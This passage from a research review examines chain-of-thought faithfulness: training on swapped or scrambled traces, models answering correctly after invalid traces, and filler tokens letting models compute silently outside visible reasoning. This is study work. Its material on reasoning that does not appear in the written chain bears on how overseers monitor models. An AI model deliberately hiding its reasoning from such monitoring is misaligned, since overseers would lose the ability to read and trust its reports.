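A more recent version of the prompt explanation focuses on the form of the chain rather than the demonstrations. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chain of thought narrows the range of likely outputs by leading the model through a template. The template starts with the given quantities or people, applies an operation to them, derives a new item, and ends with a phrase like "the answer is". "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5" follows this template.

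To test this, Yang and colleagues ran models on GSM8K with demonstrations written for GSM8K and with demonstrations from other tasks, such as the sports questions. They counted how often the outputs followed the template and compared this with accuracy. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92 in the five models they report, and statistically significant in four. They conclude that chain of thought works mainly by producing a coherent structure, rather than through the correctness of individual steps.

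The correlation can't support this conclusion. Demonstrations about sports change the topic and the operations as well as the template, and any of these changes could lower accuracy on mathematics problems. There were also few data points for each model. In a two-sided test, a correlation of 0.75 fails to reach significance at the 5% level only if there are seven points or fewer. And a model that is solving a problem correctly will tend to write quantities, operations and results in order, so successful reasoning could produce the template rather than result from it.

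We can separate the two by keeping the template and changing the numbers. Bao and colleagues came close to this with the random-number edits described earlier, which left the words and layout in place. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply, so its answers depended on the digits and not only on the form. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed under the same edits, which fits the template account better but has other possible explanations.

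Yang and colleagues also found that, with a chain of thought, the model gave higher probabilities to the words in the closing phrase and spread its predictions over fewer tokens. This is good evidence of narrowing, but a model that uses its written steps would show the same pattern. Before the calculation, several numbers may plausibly follow "the answer is", but once the model has written "3 + 2 = 5", there is little doubt about which number should come next.

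They counted active neurons in the model's MLP blocks. In the final layers, chain of thought reduced the count on tasks with open-ended answers, such as GSM8K, and increased it on tasks with a fixed set of options. They interpret the reduction as pruning and the increase as amplification. However, they didn't switch any of these neurons on or off to see whether accuracy changed, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and their proposed mechanisms are hypotheses.

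*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes an experiment that sets the output of selected attention heads to zero. In the examples given, the model then sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the final answer, or confused the demonstrations with the question it had to solve. This suggests that some heads help maintain the format of a worked solution. But disabling selected heads also caused errors in plain arithmetic without a chain of thought. Given "28.0 - 15.0 =", the model answered 28.0, whereas it still gave the correct answer, 13.0, when random heads were disabled. Because the intervention also damages arithmetic, these examples don't isolate the contribution of the format.

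### Models that need no demonstrations

In 2022, researchers could already get a chain of thought without demonstrations by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step". In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked whether demonstrations still add anything to such an instruction. They tested recent open models, including the Qwen2.5 series, on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of math problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step, so the model wrote a chain with or without demonstrations.

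At first, the demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K, but mostly because they made the answer easier for the scoring program to find. Common evaluation programs take the last number in the output as the answer. Models without demonstrations often put the answer in a box and then kept writing, so the program could pick the wrong number. When Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, the strong models did about as well without demonstrations, and often better.

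Better demonstrations, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, gave at most small improvements over no demonstrations. Replacing half the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually did little harm. Weaker or older models, such as Llama-2-7B, still improved significantly with demonstrations after the scoring correction. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to these models not having learned the necessary reasoning patterns in training.

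Experiments by Wang and colleagues gave an early sign of the same shift. None of the damaged demonstrations had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had already trained to write chains of thought for arithmetic and factual questions. Bad demonstrations may do no harm to a model that can already reason through a type of problem without them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model's accuracy depends on the chain it writes itself.

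The prompt explanation in its original form can't account for the gains of reasoning models, because they write long chains without demonstrations. A version of it could still apply to their training, which might teach a format or habit that raises accuracy whatever the steps contain. To test this, researchers have to change the reasoning that models learn from, for instance by training them on wrong traces.

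## Training on meaningless reasoning text that still raises accuracy

In some experiments, training models on reasoning from the wrong problem raised accuracy as much as training them on correct reasoning. This suggests that the gain doesn't require valid reasoning text, at least on those tasks. But it doesn't show that models in general ignore the reasoning they write when they answer. Training on irrelevant reasoning rewards a model for ignoring it, whereas training on correct reasoning may teach a model to rely on it. The two models could be equally accurate but reach their answers in different ways.

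### Mazes with the wrong search trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task where a program can check every step: finding a path through a 30 × 30 maze. The reasoning text, or trace, is a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of cells it could explore next and repeatedly picks the cell *n* with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

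where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The log has an entry for each cell that A\* adds to the list and another for each cell it explores. If the start is at (2, 3) and the goal at (5, 7), the entry that adds the start to the list is "create 2 3 c0 c7". The answer, a path to the goal, comes after the log.

They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, using only data from these mazes. The first model's data contained just the mazes and their solutions. The second model's data also included the correct trace for each maze, while the third's included a trace from a different maze. In this "swapped" data, the solutions were still correct, but each trace described different walls and a different start and goal.

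The figures below are percentages of test mazes for which the model gave a legal path to the goal. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two kinds can have them. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes of one kind.

| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Solution only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
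| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on correct traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes by 70 points, and training on swapped traces raised it by 73, even though the models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. These models also did better than those trained on correct traces on most of the unfamiliar kinds of maze, by as much as 33 points. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall comparison with different starting weights, and separately with a different shuffle of the traces, and the models trained on swapped traces again scored higher.

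We don't know what the swapped traces contributed. They may have taught the model general facts about the grid, such as which cells are neighbours, or the extra tokens may have let it do computation that the text doesn't show. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt that makes the problem easier for the model, even if it means nothing to a human reader.

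Surprisingly, training on correct traces also led to lower accuracy than training on irrelevant ones, possibly because correct traces are harder for a model to produce. Across the five test sets, 31% of the outputs of the random-wall model trained on correct traces contained malformed entries, compared with 4% for the random-wall model trained on swapped traces. The correct-trace model may have relied on its traces, so that errors in them lowered its accuracy, while the swapped-trace model had learned to ignore its own.

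In a further experiment, training on swapped traces did not raise accuracy above training on solutions alone. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already been through general training, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. The model solved 98.0% of new Wilson mazes after training on swapped traces and 99.7% after training on solutions alone. On depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, it solved 76.6% with swapped traces, 78.2% with solutions alone and 99.3% with correct traces.

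The paper calls these findings largely consistent with the earlier ones because fine-tuning on the swapped traces greatly improved the model. But fine-tuning on solutions alone improved it just as much, so the swapped traces added no benefit beyond the solutions. The paper notes that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format.

### The same swap in school arithmetic

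Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap on school-style word problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Two of them had also worked on the maze study. The problems came from iGSM, a program that also records which quantities each step should use. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and so on for five operations. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

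The models had 124 million parameters and were trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested on problems with up to 23. The figures are percentages of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%, because a single zero can carry through several multiplications.

| Operations | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
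| 7 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 9 | 100.0 | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 48.9 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces. Most of those problems were short, but the model trained without traces did at least as well at every number of operations. At 15 operations, training on correct traces raised accuracy by 74 points over training without traces, while training on swapped traces gave no gain. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made little difference, so the wrong trace length wasn't the problem.

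Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they tested different kinds of difficulty. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but were the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed more sequential steps, and a single forward pass can perform only a limited number. This fits the swapped model's accuracy, which was nearly perfect up to four operations and then fell steadily.

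Another difference is that a maze answer is a whole path, so the model can keep computing as it writes, while an iGSM answer is one number. This can't be the full explanation, because the solution-only maze model also wrote out its path and still solved only 10% of Wilson mazes.

The maze result therefore seems to hold only under narrow conditions. Irrelevant traces helped small models trained from scratch on mazes, but they didn't help a pretrained model on the same mazes or a small model on arithmetic. On iGSM, traces helped only when they were related to the problem.

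### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even models that have seen only correct traces sometimes write an invalid trace and then answer correctly. Valmeekam and colleagues tested two models, each on the kind of maze it was trained on, and found that invalid traces preceded 2.3% of correct answers on Wilson mazes and 18.9% on random-wall mazes. The share rose with difficulty. When they trained a model on Wilson mazes with traces of up to 3,500 tokens and tested it on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500, it solved only 16.2%, and almost half of those solutions followed an invalid trace. For the arithmetic model trained on correct traces, the share was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23.

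Puduppully and colleagues looked at why the traces failed and found that the model need not have ignored its trace in many of these cases. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. The checking program couldn't parse 352 of these traces, for example because the model had used a letter it never defined. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity, but a model that followed its trace exactly would usually still have given the right answer. In 234 of those cases the wrong quantity had or produced the right value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero.

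Validity also remained a good guide to accuracy, even on the hardest problems in the test. Their counts imply that, at 23 operations, the model was right 94% of the time after a valid trace and 32% of the time after an invalid one. We can't be certain that the valid trace caused the correct answer, since easier problems would tend to produce both.

Reinforcement learning can weaken this relationship. Valmeekam and colleagues gave their maze models further training with GRPO, one such method. For the random-wall model trained on correct traces, accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all mazes with each outcome:

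| Outcome | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct path, valid trace | 46% | 39% |
| Correct path, invalid trace | 11% | 50% |
| Wrong path | 44% | 11% |

The whole improvement came from cases where the model wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. The Wilson model didn't show the same decline in trace validity, which barely changed as its accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%. The swapped Wilson model improved from 83.3% to 99.5% without ever writing a valid trace.

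Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate without making its traces more valid. It might have taught the random-wall model to ignore the trace, or to write a looser version of A\* that breaks the algorithm's rules but still helps to find the path. To tell these apart, someone would have to edit traces the model wrote before and after this training and compare how much the edits change its answers.

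### Invalid text that the model still uses

Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues most clearly shows the difference between an invalid trace and an unused one. They scrambled the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences in correct traces and left the rest intact. Models trained on these traces learned to write a scrambled block followed by normal steps, so none of their traces were valid.

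With 10% of the sentences scrambled, the model was as accurate as the one trained on correct traces, even at 23 operations. With 30% scrambled, it still scored 74.9% at 15 operations, three times the score of the model without traces. When every sentence was scrambled, accuracy at 15 operations dropped to 4.8%.

Two outputs from the 30% model suggest how the scrambled text helped. In one, the first readable step uses the value 13 from the scrambled block, and a later step uses 22 from the same block. Both values are correct, and so is the final answer. In the other, the correct value is 19, but the model takes 5 from the block. Its later arithmetic is correct, but because it started from the wrong value, it answers 19 instead of 10. The model seems to be reading values from the scrambled text, though these are only two examples and nobody edited the text to test this.

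The swapped model wrote almost the same three sentences for a problem about bones in sharks and another about animals in a newt enclosure. The sentences were about canned peas and canned broth, and every quantity in them was zero. The model then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. Such similar text could hardly have supplied two different answers, so the model must have worked them out from the questions.

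Text can also help in training when the model doesn't need to write it. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) describes training small models on explanations written by a larger one, with the explanation either before or after the answer. A model trained with explanations after the answer can answer without writing one first, so any gain from the explanations must have come through training. Scrambling the words of the explanations reduced accuracy far more when the model had to write them before answering. Accuracy then ranged from 19% to 45%, compared with 67% to 81% when the scrambled text came after the answer.

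Comparing models trained with correct traces, swapped traces and no traces shows whether the accuracy gain requires valid text, but not whether a model uses the text it writes at test time. Testing that requires editing the text, which the swapped maze experiment did not do. Even if it had, the result would apply only to models trained on swapped traces.

### When training makes the answer depend on the steps

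Correct training data doesn't guarantee that a model will use its steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrate the problem with a task that has only one intermediate step:

$$a \times b - c \;\rightarrow\; d - c \;\rightarrow\; o$$

All arithmetic is modulo 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and the answer is 96. A model could learn to calculate 96 from the intermediate expression, 18 − 19, or directly from the original one. If every training example is consistent, both methods give perfect answers, so we can't tell from the training data or the model's accuracy which one it learned.

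They therefore replaced *d* with a random number. If 18 becomes 30, a model that uses the middle step should answer 11 instead of 96. Their measure, the interventional non-flip rate, is the share of problems where the model's preferred answer stays the same:

$$\text{INR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{o}(\text{prompt}_i, \text{step}_i) = \hat{o}(\text{prompt}_i, \text{edited step}_i)\}$$

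Here *ô* is the answer the model considers most likely. A rate near zero means that the answer depends on the step.

With consistent training data, the rate was close to zero, so the models had learned to use the middle step even though they could have skipped it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong think this is because training favours the simpler of two rules that work equally well. Calculating 18 − 19 takes one operation, while starting again from 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. Models were less likely to skip the middle step when the original expression had three operations, which supports this explanation.

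They then added errors to the training data. In some examples they changed a number in the prompt, and in others they changed the middle step, *d*, but the final answer always came from the original numbers. The models kept using the middle step while errors in it were rare, but above a certain error rate the non-flip rate rose sharply. That threshold depended on how often the prompt contained errors.

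Swapped traces are an extreme case of this kind of error. They carry no information about the answer, so a model does best by ignoring them. This may also be why swapping only some of the traces hurt accuracy more than swapping them all when Valmeekam and colleagues used a smaller training set of mazes. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 64.7% with a quarter swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped, but it recovered when all were swapped. They take this to mean that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. Another possible explanation is that a model trained on a mixture can neither rely on its trace nor safely ignore it.

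A model's dependence on its steps can also change during training. Wang, Alazali and Zhong found that when the training data had moderate errors, models first learned the format, then used the middle step, and later began to skip it. Between using the step and skipping it, the models became less certain of their answers, which the researchers interpret as an early form of checking the step against the prompt. The added uncertainty is weak evidence of checking, because two sources that point to different answers could produce it without any verification.

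Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found what looks like the opposite order. They trained small transformers on invented facts about 1,000 entities, then asked questions such as which of three people is tallest. The trace lists each person's height before the answer. To see whether the answer and the trace agreed, they measured

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answer} - \text{accuracy of the answer and trace together}$$

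On comparison and sorting tasks, the gap was near zero at first, grew as the models began to answer correctly after wrong traces, and closed late in training. It was larger and lasted longer on harder tasks. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow the trace.

A gap between the answer score and the combined score can appear without a shortcut. Suppose three people's heights are 65, 72 and 68, and the model writes 66, 72 and 68. The trace is wrong, but a model that uses it will still pick the right person. In sorting, the gap is also wider because the answer score gives partial credit and the combined score doesn't. The values in the traces became accurate faster than the answers did, so the models didn't generally learn to answer before they learned the steps. A shortcut is also possible when there is no gap, because a model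 could write a correct trace and work out the answer separately.

Their task with chained facts gives better evidence that the written steps matter. To name the country where Alice's employer has its headquarters, for example, the model has to find the company, then the city, then the country. On two-step questions about entities that had not appeared in multi-step training examples, the model trained with traces scored 100%, while the model trained to answer directly scored 0%. The direct model also scored 100% on familiar entities, but any shortcuts it had learned for them did not carry over to new ones.

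Correct steps didn't always lead to a correct answer, however. In another task, the model had to find the one entity that met two conditions, and its trace listed the candidates for each. On new entities, it got 93% of these intermediate results right but only 1% of the final answers, because it couldn't find the entity that appeared in both lists.

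## Extra computation at tokens that say nothing

Small models solved more mazes after training on the wrong search logs, possibly because the extra tokens let them do computation that the text didn't show. Researchers can test this idea more directly by replacing the chain of thought with filler tokens, such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, and using the same filler for every question. The filler carries no information about any particular question, so any gain in accuracy must come from something other than the content.

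### How a row of dots can help

A model computes a state for each dot in every layer, just as it does for a word, so 50 dots add 3,000 states in a model with 60 layers. Suppose the dots follow a question about the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Attention heads at one dot can read "tungsten" from the question, and the MLP blocks there can look up 74. Another dot can hold 6, the atomic number of carbon. The answer position can then read both numbers in a later layer and add them.

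Later positions can get the results from a dot only through the KV cache, because the dot itself is the same whatever the model computed there. The filler has to come after the question, because no position can attend to later ones. Adding dots doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence, which is limited by its number of layers, so we expect dots to help most when the work divides into parts that the model can do in parallel.

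### Early tests found no benefit

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing its chain of thought with filler made of periods. The filler ranged from no periods to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. Adding filler didn't raise accuracy, and on some benchmarks accuracy fell slightly.

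Only one of the eight benchmarks, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, was a demanding test, though. A chain of thought raised accuracy on it from 28% to 43%, and filler reproduced none of that gain. On the other seven, a chain of thought added less than five points, so filler had little gain to reproduce.

Perhaps the model didn't benefit because it had never learned to use meaningless tokens. Goyal and colleagues tried to teach this in *Think before you speak* by adding a special "pause" token to the vocabulary. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), pause tokens improved accuracy on a range of benchmarks when they were used from the start of pretraining, but the results were mixed when they were first introduced in fine-tuning.

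### Small transformers that learned to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for a task where filler should help in principle. They chose 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of short vectors and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero, ignoring tens:

$$\exists\, i, j, k \text{ distinct}: \quad x_i + x_j + x_k = \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

For example, (1, 0), (7, 3) and (2, 7) add up to (10, 10), which counts as zero. An attention layer compares positions in pairs, so checking every group of three is hard for a small model. With enough dots, each dot can add up one pair of vectors and, in the next layer, look for a third vector that brings the total to zero. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one.

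A four-layer model with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 100% accuracy with dots on lists of 12 vectors. A model trained to answer directly stayed at 66%, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six vectors, models could learn the task with or without dots.

To test whether the model computed anything useful at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The states at the dots clearly contained information useful for the answer, though this doesn't prove that the model used the method above.

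Learning to use the dots required very specific training data. Half of the successful model's training examples had dots, and the other half had a written chain that listed the sum of each pair. The model can compute these sums in parallel at separate dots. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. When they used chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do, the model got no benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary text contains few chains whose steps can be done in parallel, which seemed to explain why commercial models couldn't use filler.

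A second task allows a direct comparison between filler and a written chain. The model has to count the pairs of vectors that add up to zero, but a shift disguises every digit, and the prompt reveals which shift only at the end. The written chain lists the vectors with the disguise removed. The filler just repeats the disguised vectors, with a dot after each. These are the best results from five runs:

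| Text before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7 |
| Filler | 93.6 |
| Written chain | 95.1 |

Filler tokens reproduced 14.9 of the 16.4 points gained from the chain, or 91%. On this task, a trained model needs the extra token positions but hardly needs the content of the chain.

### Large models that nobody trained to use filler

By late 2025, some commercial models could benefit from filler without special training. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in December 2025 that filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without reasoning. Repeating the problem had the same effect. One likely reason is that the model processes each word using only the text up to that point, so a second copy lets it use the whole problem at every word. The repeated vectors in the disguised-pairs task help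 in a similar way, because the model can use the shift when it processes them again.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran a broader test with 13 models. Each prompt contained ten example problems with answers but no reasoning, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The two tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, similar to ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2. The figures are percentages of correct answers for seven of the models on the same 1,000 problems per task.

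| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

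In nested arithmetic, the three models that gained from filler already solved a fair share of the problems. DeepSeek V3.2 did too, but it did not gain. Filler did not help models that mostly failed, so it seems to extend an ability the model already has.

Several controls with Opus 4.5, using the repeated word "pause" as filler, support the idea that the model computes something at the filler positions. Filler raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when it came after the question, but by only 1.6 when it came before. The gain stayed the same when the researchers removed the prompt's sentence about filler, so the model wasn't simply following an instruction to think harder.

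The largest reported gain, Claude Opus 4.6's apparent improvement from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic, is probably an artefact. Researchers can't write the filler into that model's reply, so they asked it to produce the filler itself, and in about 90% of its outputs it also wrote out some reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the remaining ones probably came from easier problems. Under similar conditions, Opus 4.5 also wrote out reasoning in 61% of its outputs, and its apparent accuracy was 67.4%. When the researchers supplied the word "Answer:" to stop it reasoning, its accuracy was 57% to 58%.

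The choice of filler matters, not just the number of positions it adds. With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B gained nothing on multiplication from using counting as filler, but all 17 kinds of filler helped it count the variables in code. Lists of animals or fruits cut the newer Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs.

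Smaller models may benefit too. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, from filler such as periods or line breaks. That is the best result across several models, six kinds of filler and many lengths, and padding tokens often hurt performance badly. On multiple-choice questions, filler might also raise a small model's score by helping it put its answer in the right form, rather than through extra computation.

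### Filler on four tasks with known intermediate values

To find out what happens at the filler positions, Brauer and colleagues needed models whose internal states they could read. They used DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and chose four tasks in which the intermediate values are known:

- **One fact plus a number.** What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?
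- **Two facts.** What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?
- **Letter of a name.** Which letter comes last in the name of the capital of Haryana, a state in India?
- **System of equations.** If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? (The real prompts also include variables that don't matter.)

Each prompt gave five worked examples with filler and told the model to answer immediately. For the first task, the researchers kept only facts the model could recall when asked directly, so a wrong answer is unlikely to mean it didn't know a fact such as Mozart's age. The figures are percentages of correct answers without and with filler.

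| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two facts | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter of a name | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

Kimi K2 was tested on a slightly easier version of the equations, so the two figures in the last row aren't comparable. Counting filler turned 9% of DeepSeek's answers on two facts from wrong to right, but its overall gain was negligible, so the filler must also have turned many from right to wrong.

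Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet worked about equally well on the first task, while scrambled numbers or letters did about ten points worse. As the filler got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. Filler before the question gave no gain, as with Opus 4.5. The effect isn't universal among large models, since Qwen 3 480B improved by four points on letters and not at all on addition.

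Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to reason at length, showed similar gains with its reasoning suppressed. It also benefited from filler it wrote itself. On the equations, its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover the 71% of attempts in which it followed the format.

### What the model computes at the dots

When filler is added, the answer position attends less to the question and more to the dots. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, it gave the question 15.8% of its attention without filler and 3–4% with filler. The filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. In the middle layers, the dots gave 5–12% of their attention to the question, and later dots also attended to earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer, but attention weights don't show what the model passes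 along this route.

To look for intermediate values, researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position, considering only tokens that are numbers. In the two-fact task, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the start of the filler and the second further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Among the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the top-ranked number at the best position for each value matched the first fact in 79% of cases, the second in 58% and the sum in 88%.

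When DeepSeek V3 answered incorrectly, both atomic numbers were still present but their sum usually wasn't. With ten dots, the sum was among the top two numbers for 21.7% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. So the model typically found both numbers but failed to add them, which may be why filler helped it so little on this task.

A value can be readable without having any effect, so Brauer and colleagues also swapped the contents of the KV cache between questions. For example, one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and another asks for Kierkegaard's age at death plus 93 (135). They ran both, then replaced the cached keys and values at the dots in the Mozart run with those from the Kierkegaard run. If 135 becomes more likely, the dots must have held information specific to Kierkegaard.

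With 100 dots, the transplant typically raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place among possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all cases, and in 22% of those where it had originally answered the other question correctly and this one incorrectly. On the equations, the other question's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but switched to the other question's answer in only 6%, so the transplant more often led to a third answer than to the other question's.

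A low rate of complete swaps is not surprising, because the transplant changes only the information that reaches the answer position through the dots, and that position can still read the original question directly. The results show that the content of the dots influences the answer, but not that the answer depends on the dots alone.

In a more precise version with 50 dots, they transplanted only the 12 positions where the logit lens could often read the first atomic number. This produced 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region, which includes a few tokens besides the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions had much less effect and never caused a complete swap. The lens readings therefore seem to show where the model stores the number, at least on this task.

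### A single pass spread over many positions

Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written reasoning on the systems of equations. In the example above, the model starts from 50, doubles it to 100, subtracts 21 to get 79, doubles that to 158, and subtracts 29 to get 129. They used the logit lens to find where each value appeared in DeepSeek V3, averaging over 500 questions in each condition.

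Without filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, with earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across many positions. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler run looked more like a direct answer computed over more positions than like a written chain with the words removed.

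We should be careful with this comparison, because it rests on how averaged heatmaps look for a single task, and Brauer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that the two methods are different algorithms. But it fits how transformers work, because a 79 re-enters at the bottom layer if the model writes it out, but not if the model holds it only in the state at a dot.

### When filler helps without reading the question

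Filler can also raise accuracy when the model can't use it to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so computation at the filler could not use the question. Without worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% on multiplication with no filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% when the filler was cut off from the question.

In this case, the extra computation can't have involved the numbers to be multiplied. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may instead change how attention is distributed, or that it works by moving the answer to a later position. A gain from filler is therefore not enough to show that a model is reasoning silently. The evidence for silent reasoning is much stronger for DeepSeek V3, where the transplants show that the filler carries information about the particular question. Outsiders can't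 run either test on Opus 4.5 or other closed models. Filler doesn't help when it is placed before the question, but this doesn't settle whether those models reason silently, because that placement also changes what comes immediately before the answer.

Attempts to train the ability into Qwen3-235B haven't worked either. Baherwani and colleagues fine-tuned it on filler sequences from Opus 4.5, and separately used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers after filler. Both methods made the model better at the task, but it did about as well without the filler. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, it scored 73.6% with filler and 73.2% without. It is still unclear which part of the newer models' training enabled them to use filler.

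### How much of the gain filler can account for

Few studies directly compare filler with a full chain of thought. Filler produced 91% of the chain's gain in a small model that Pfau and colleagues trained for the purpose, but none of it in Lanham and colleagues' test on AQuA. Baherwani and colleagues say that in recent large models the gains from filler are small compared with those from a chain of thought on the same problems, but they give no figures for the chain.

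We can still work out a minimum. No chain can raise accuracy above 100%, so if the chain helps at all, the filler's gain as a share of the chain's gain is at least

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with filler} - \text{direct accuracy}}{100 - \text{direct accuracy}}$$

| Model and task | Direct | With filler | Minimum share of the chain's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, system of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 43% |
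| DeepSeek V3, one fact plus a number | 54 | 72 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, nested arithmetic | 45.8 | 57.0 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition mathematics | 45 | 51 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3, two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 4% |

On some tasks, filler gives a substantial part of the gain that a chain of thought could give, and "small" seems to understate that part for Opus 4.5 on multiplication. But these are mostly short problems, chosen because a model can sometimes solve them without writing anything. The share is lowest for two-fact addition and competition mathematics. Filler gave no gain where a model can hardly solve any problems directly, as with Qwen3.5-397B on nested arithmetic.

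The shares compare the sizes of two gains, which may have different causes. Even if dots and a written chain raised accuracy equally, the model might use the chain by reading its steps. The heatmaps for DeepSeek V3 suggest that it does, since intermediate values were spread across the dots but appeared in the written text where the model was about to write them. To measure how much silent computation contributes to the gain from an ordinary chain, researchers would have to change the cached states at its less informative words while leaving the written values alone.

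## What written steps add that extra tokens cannot

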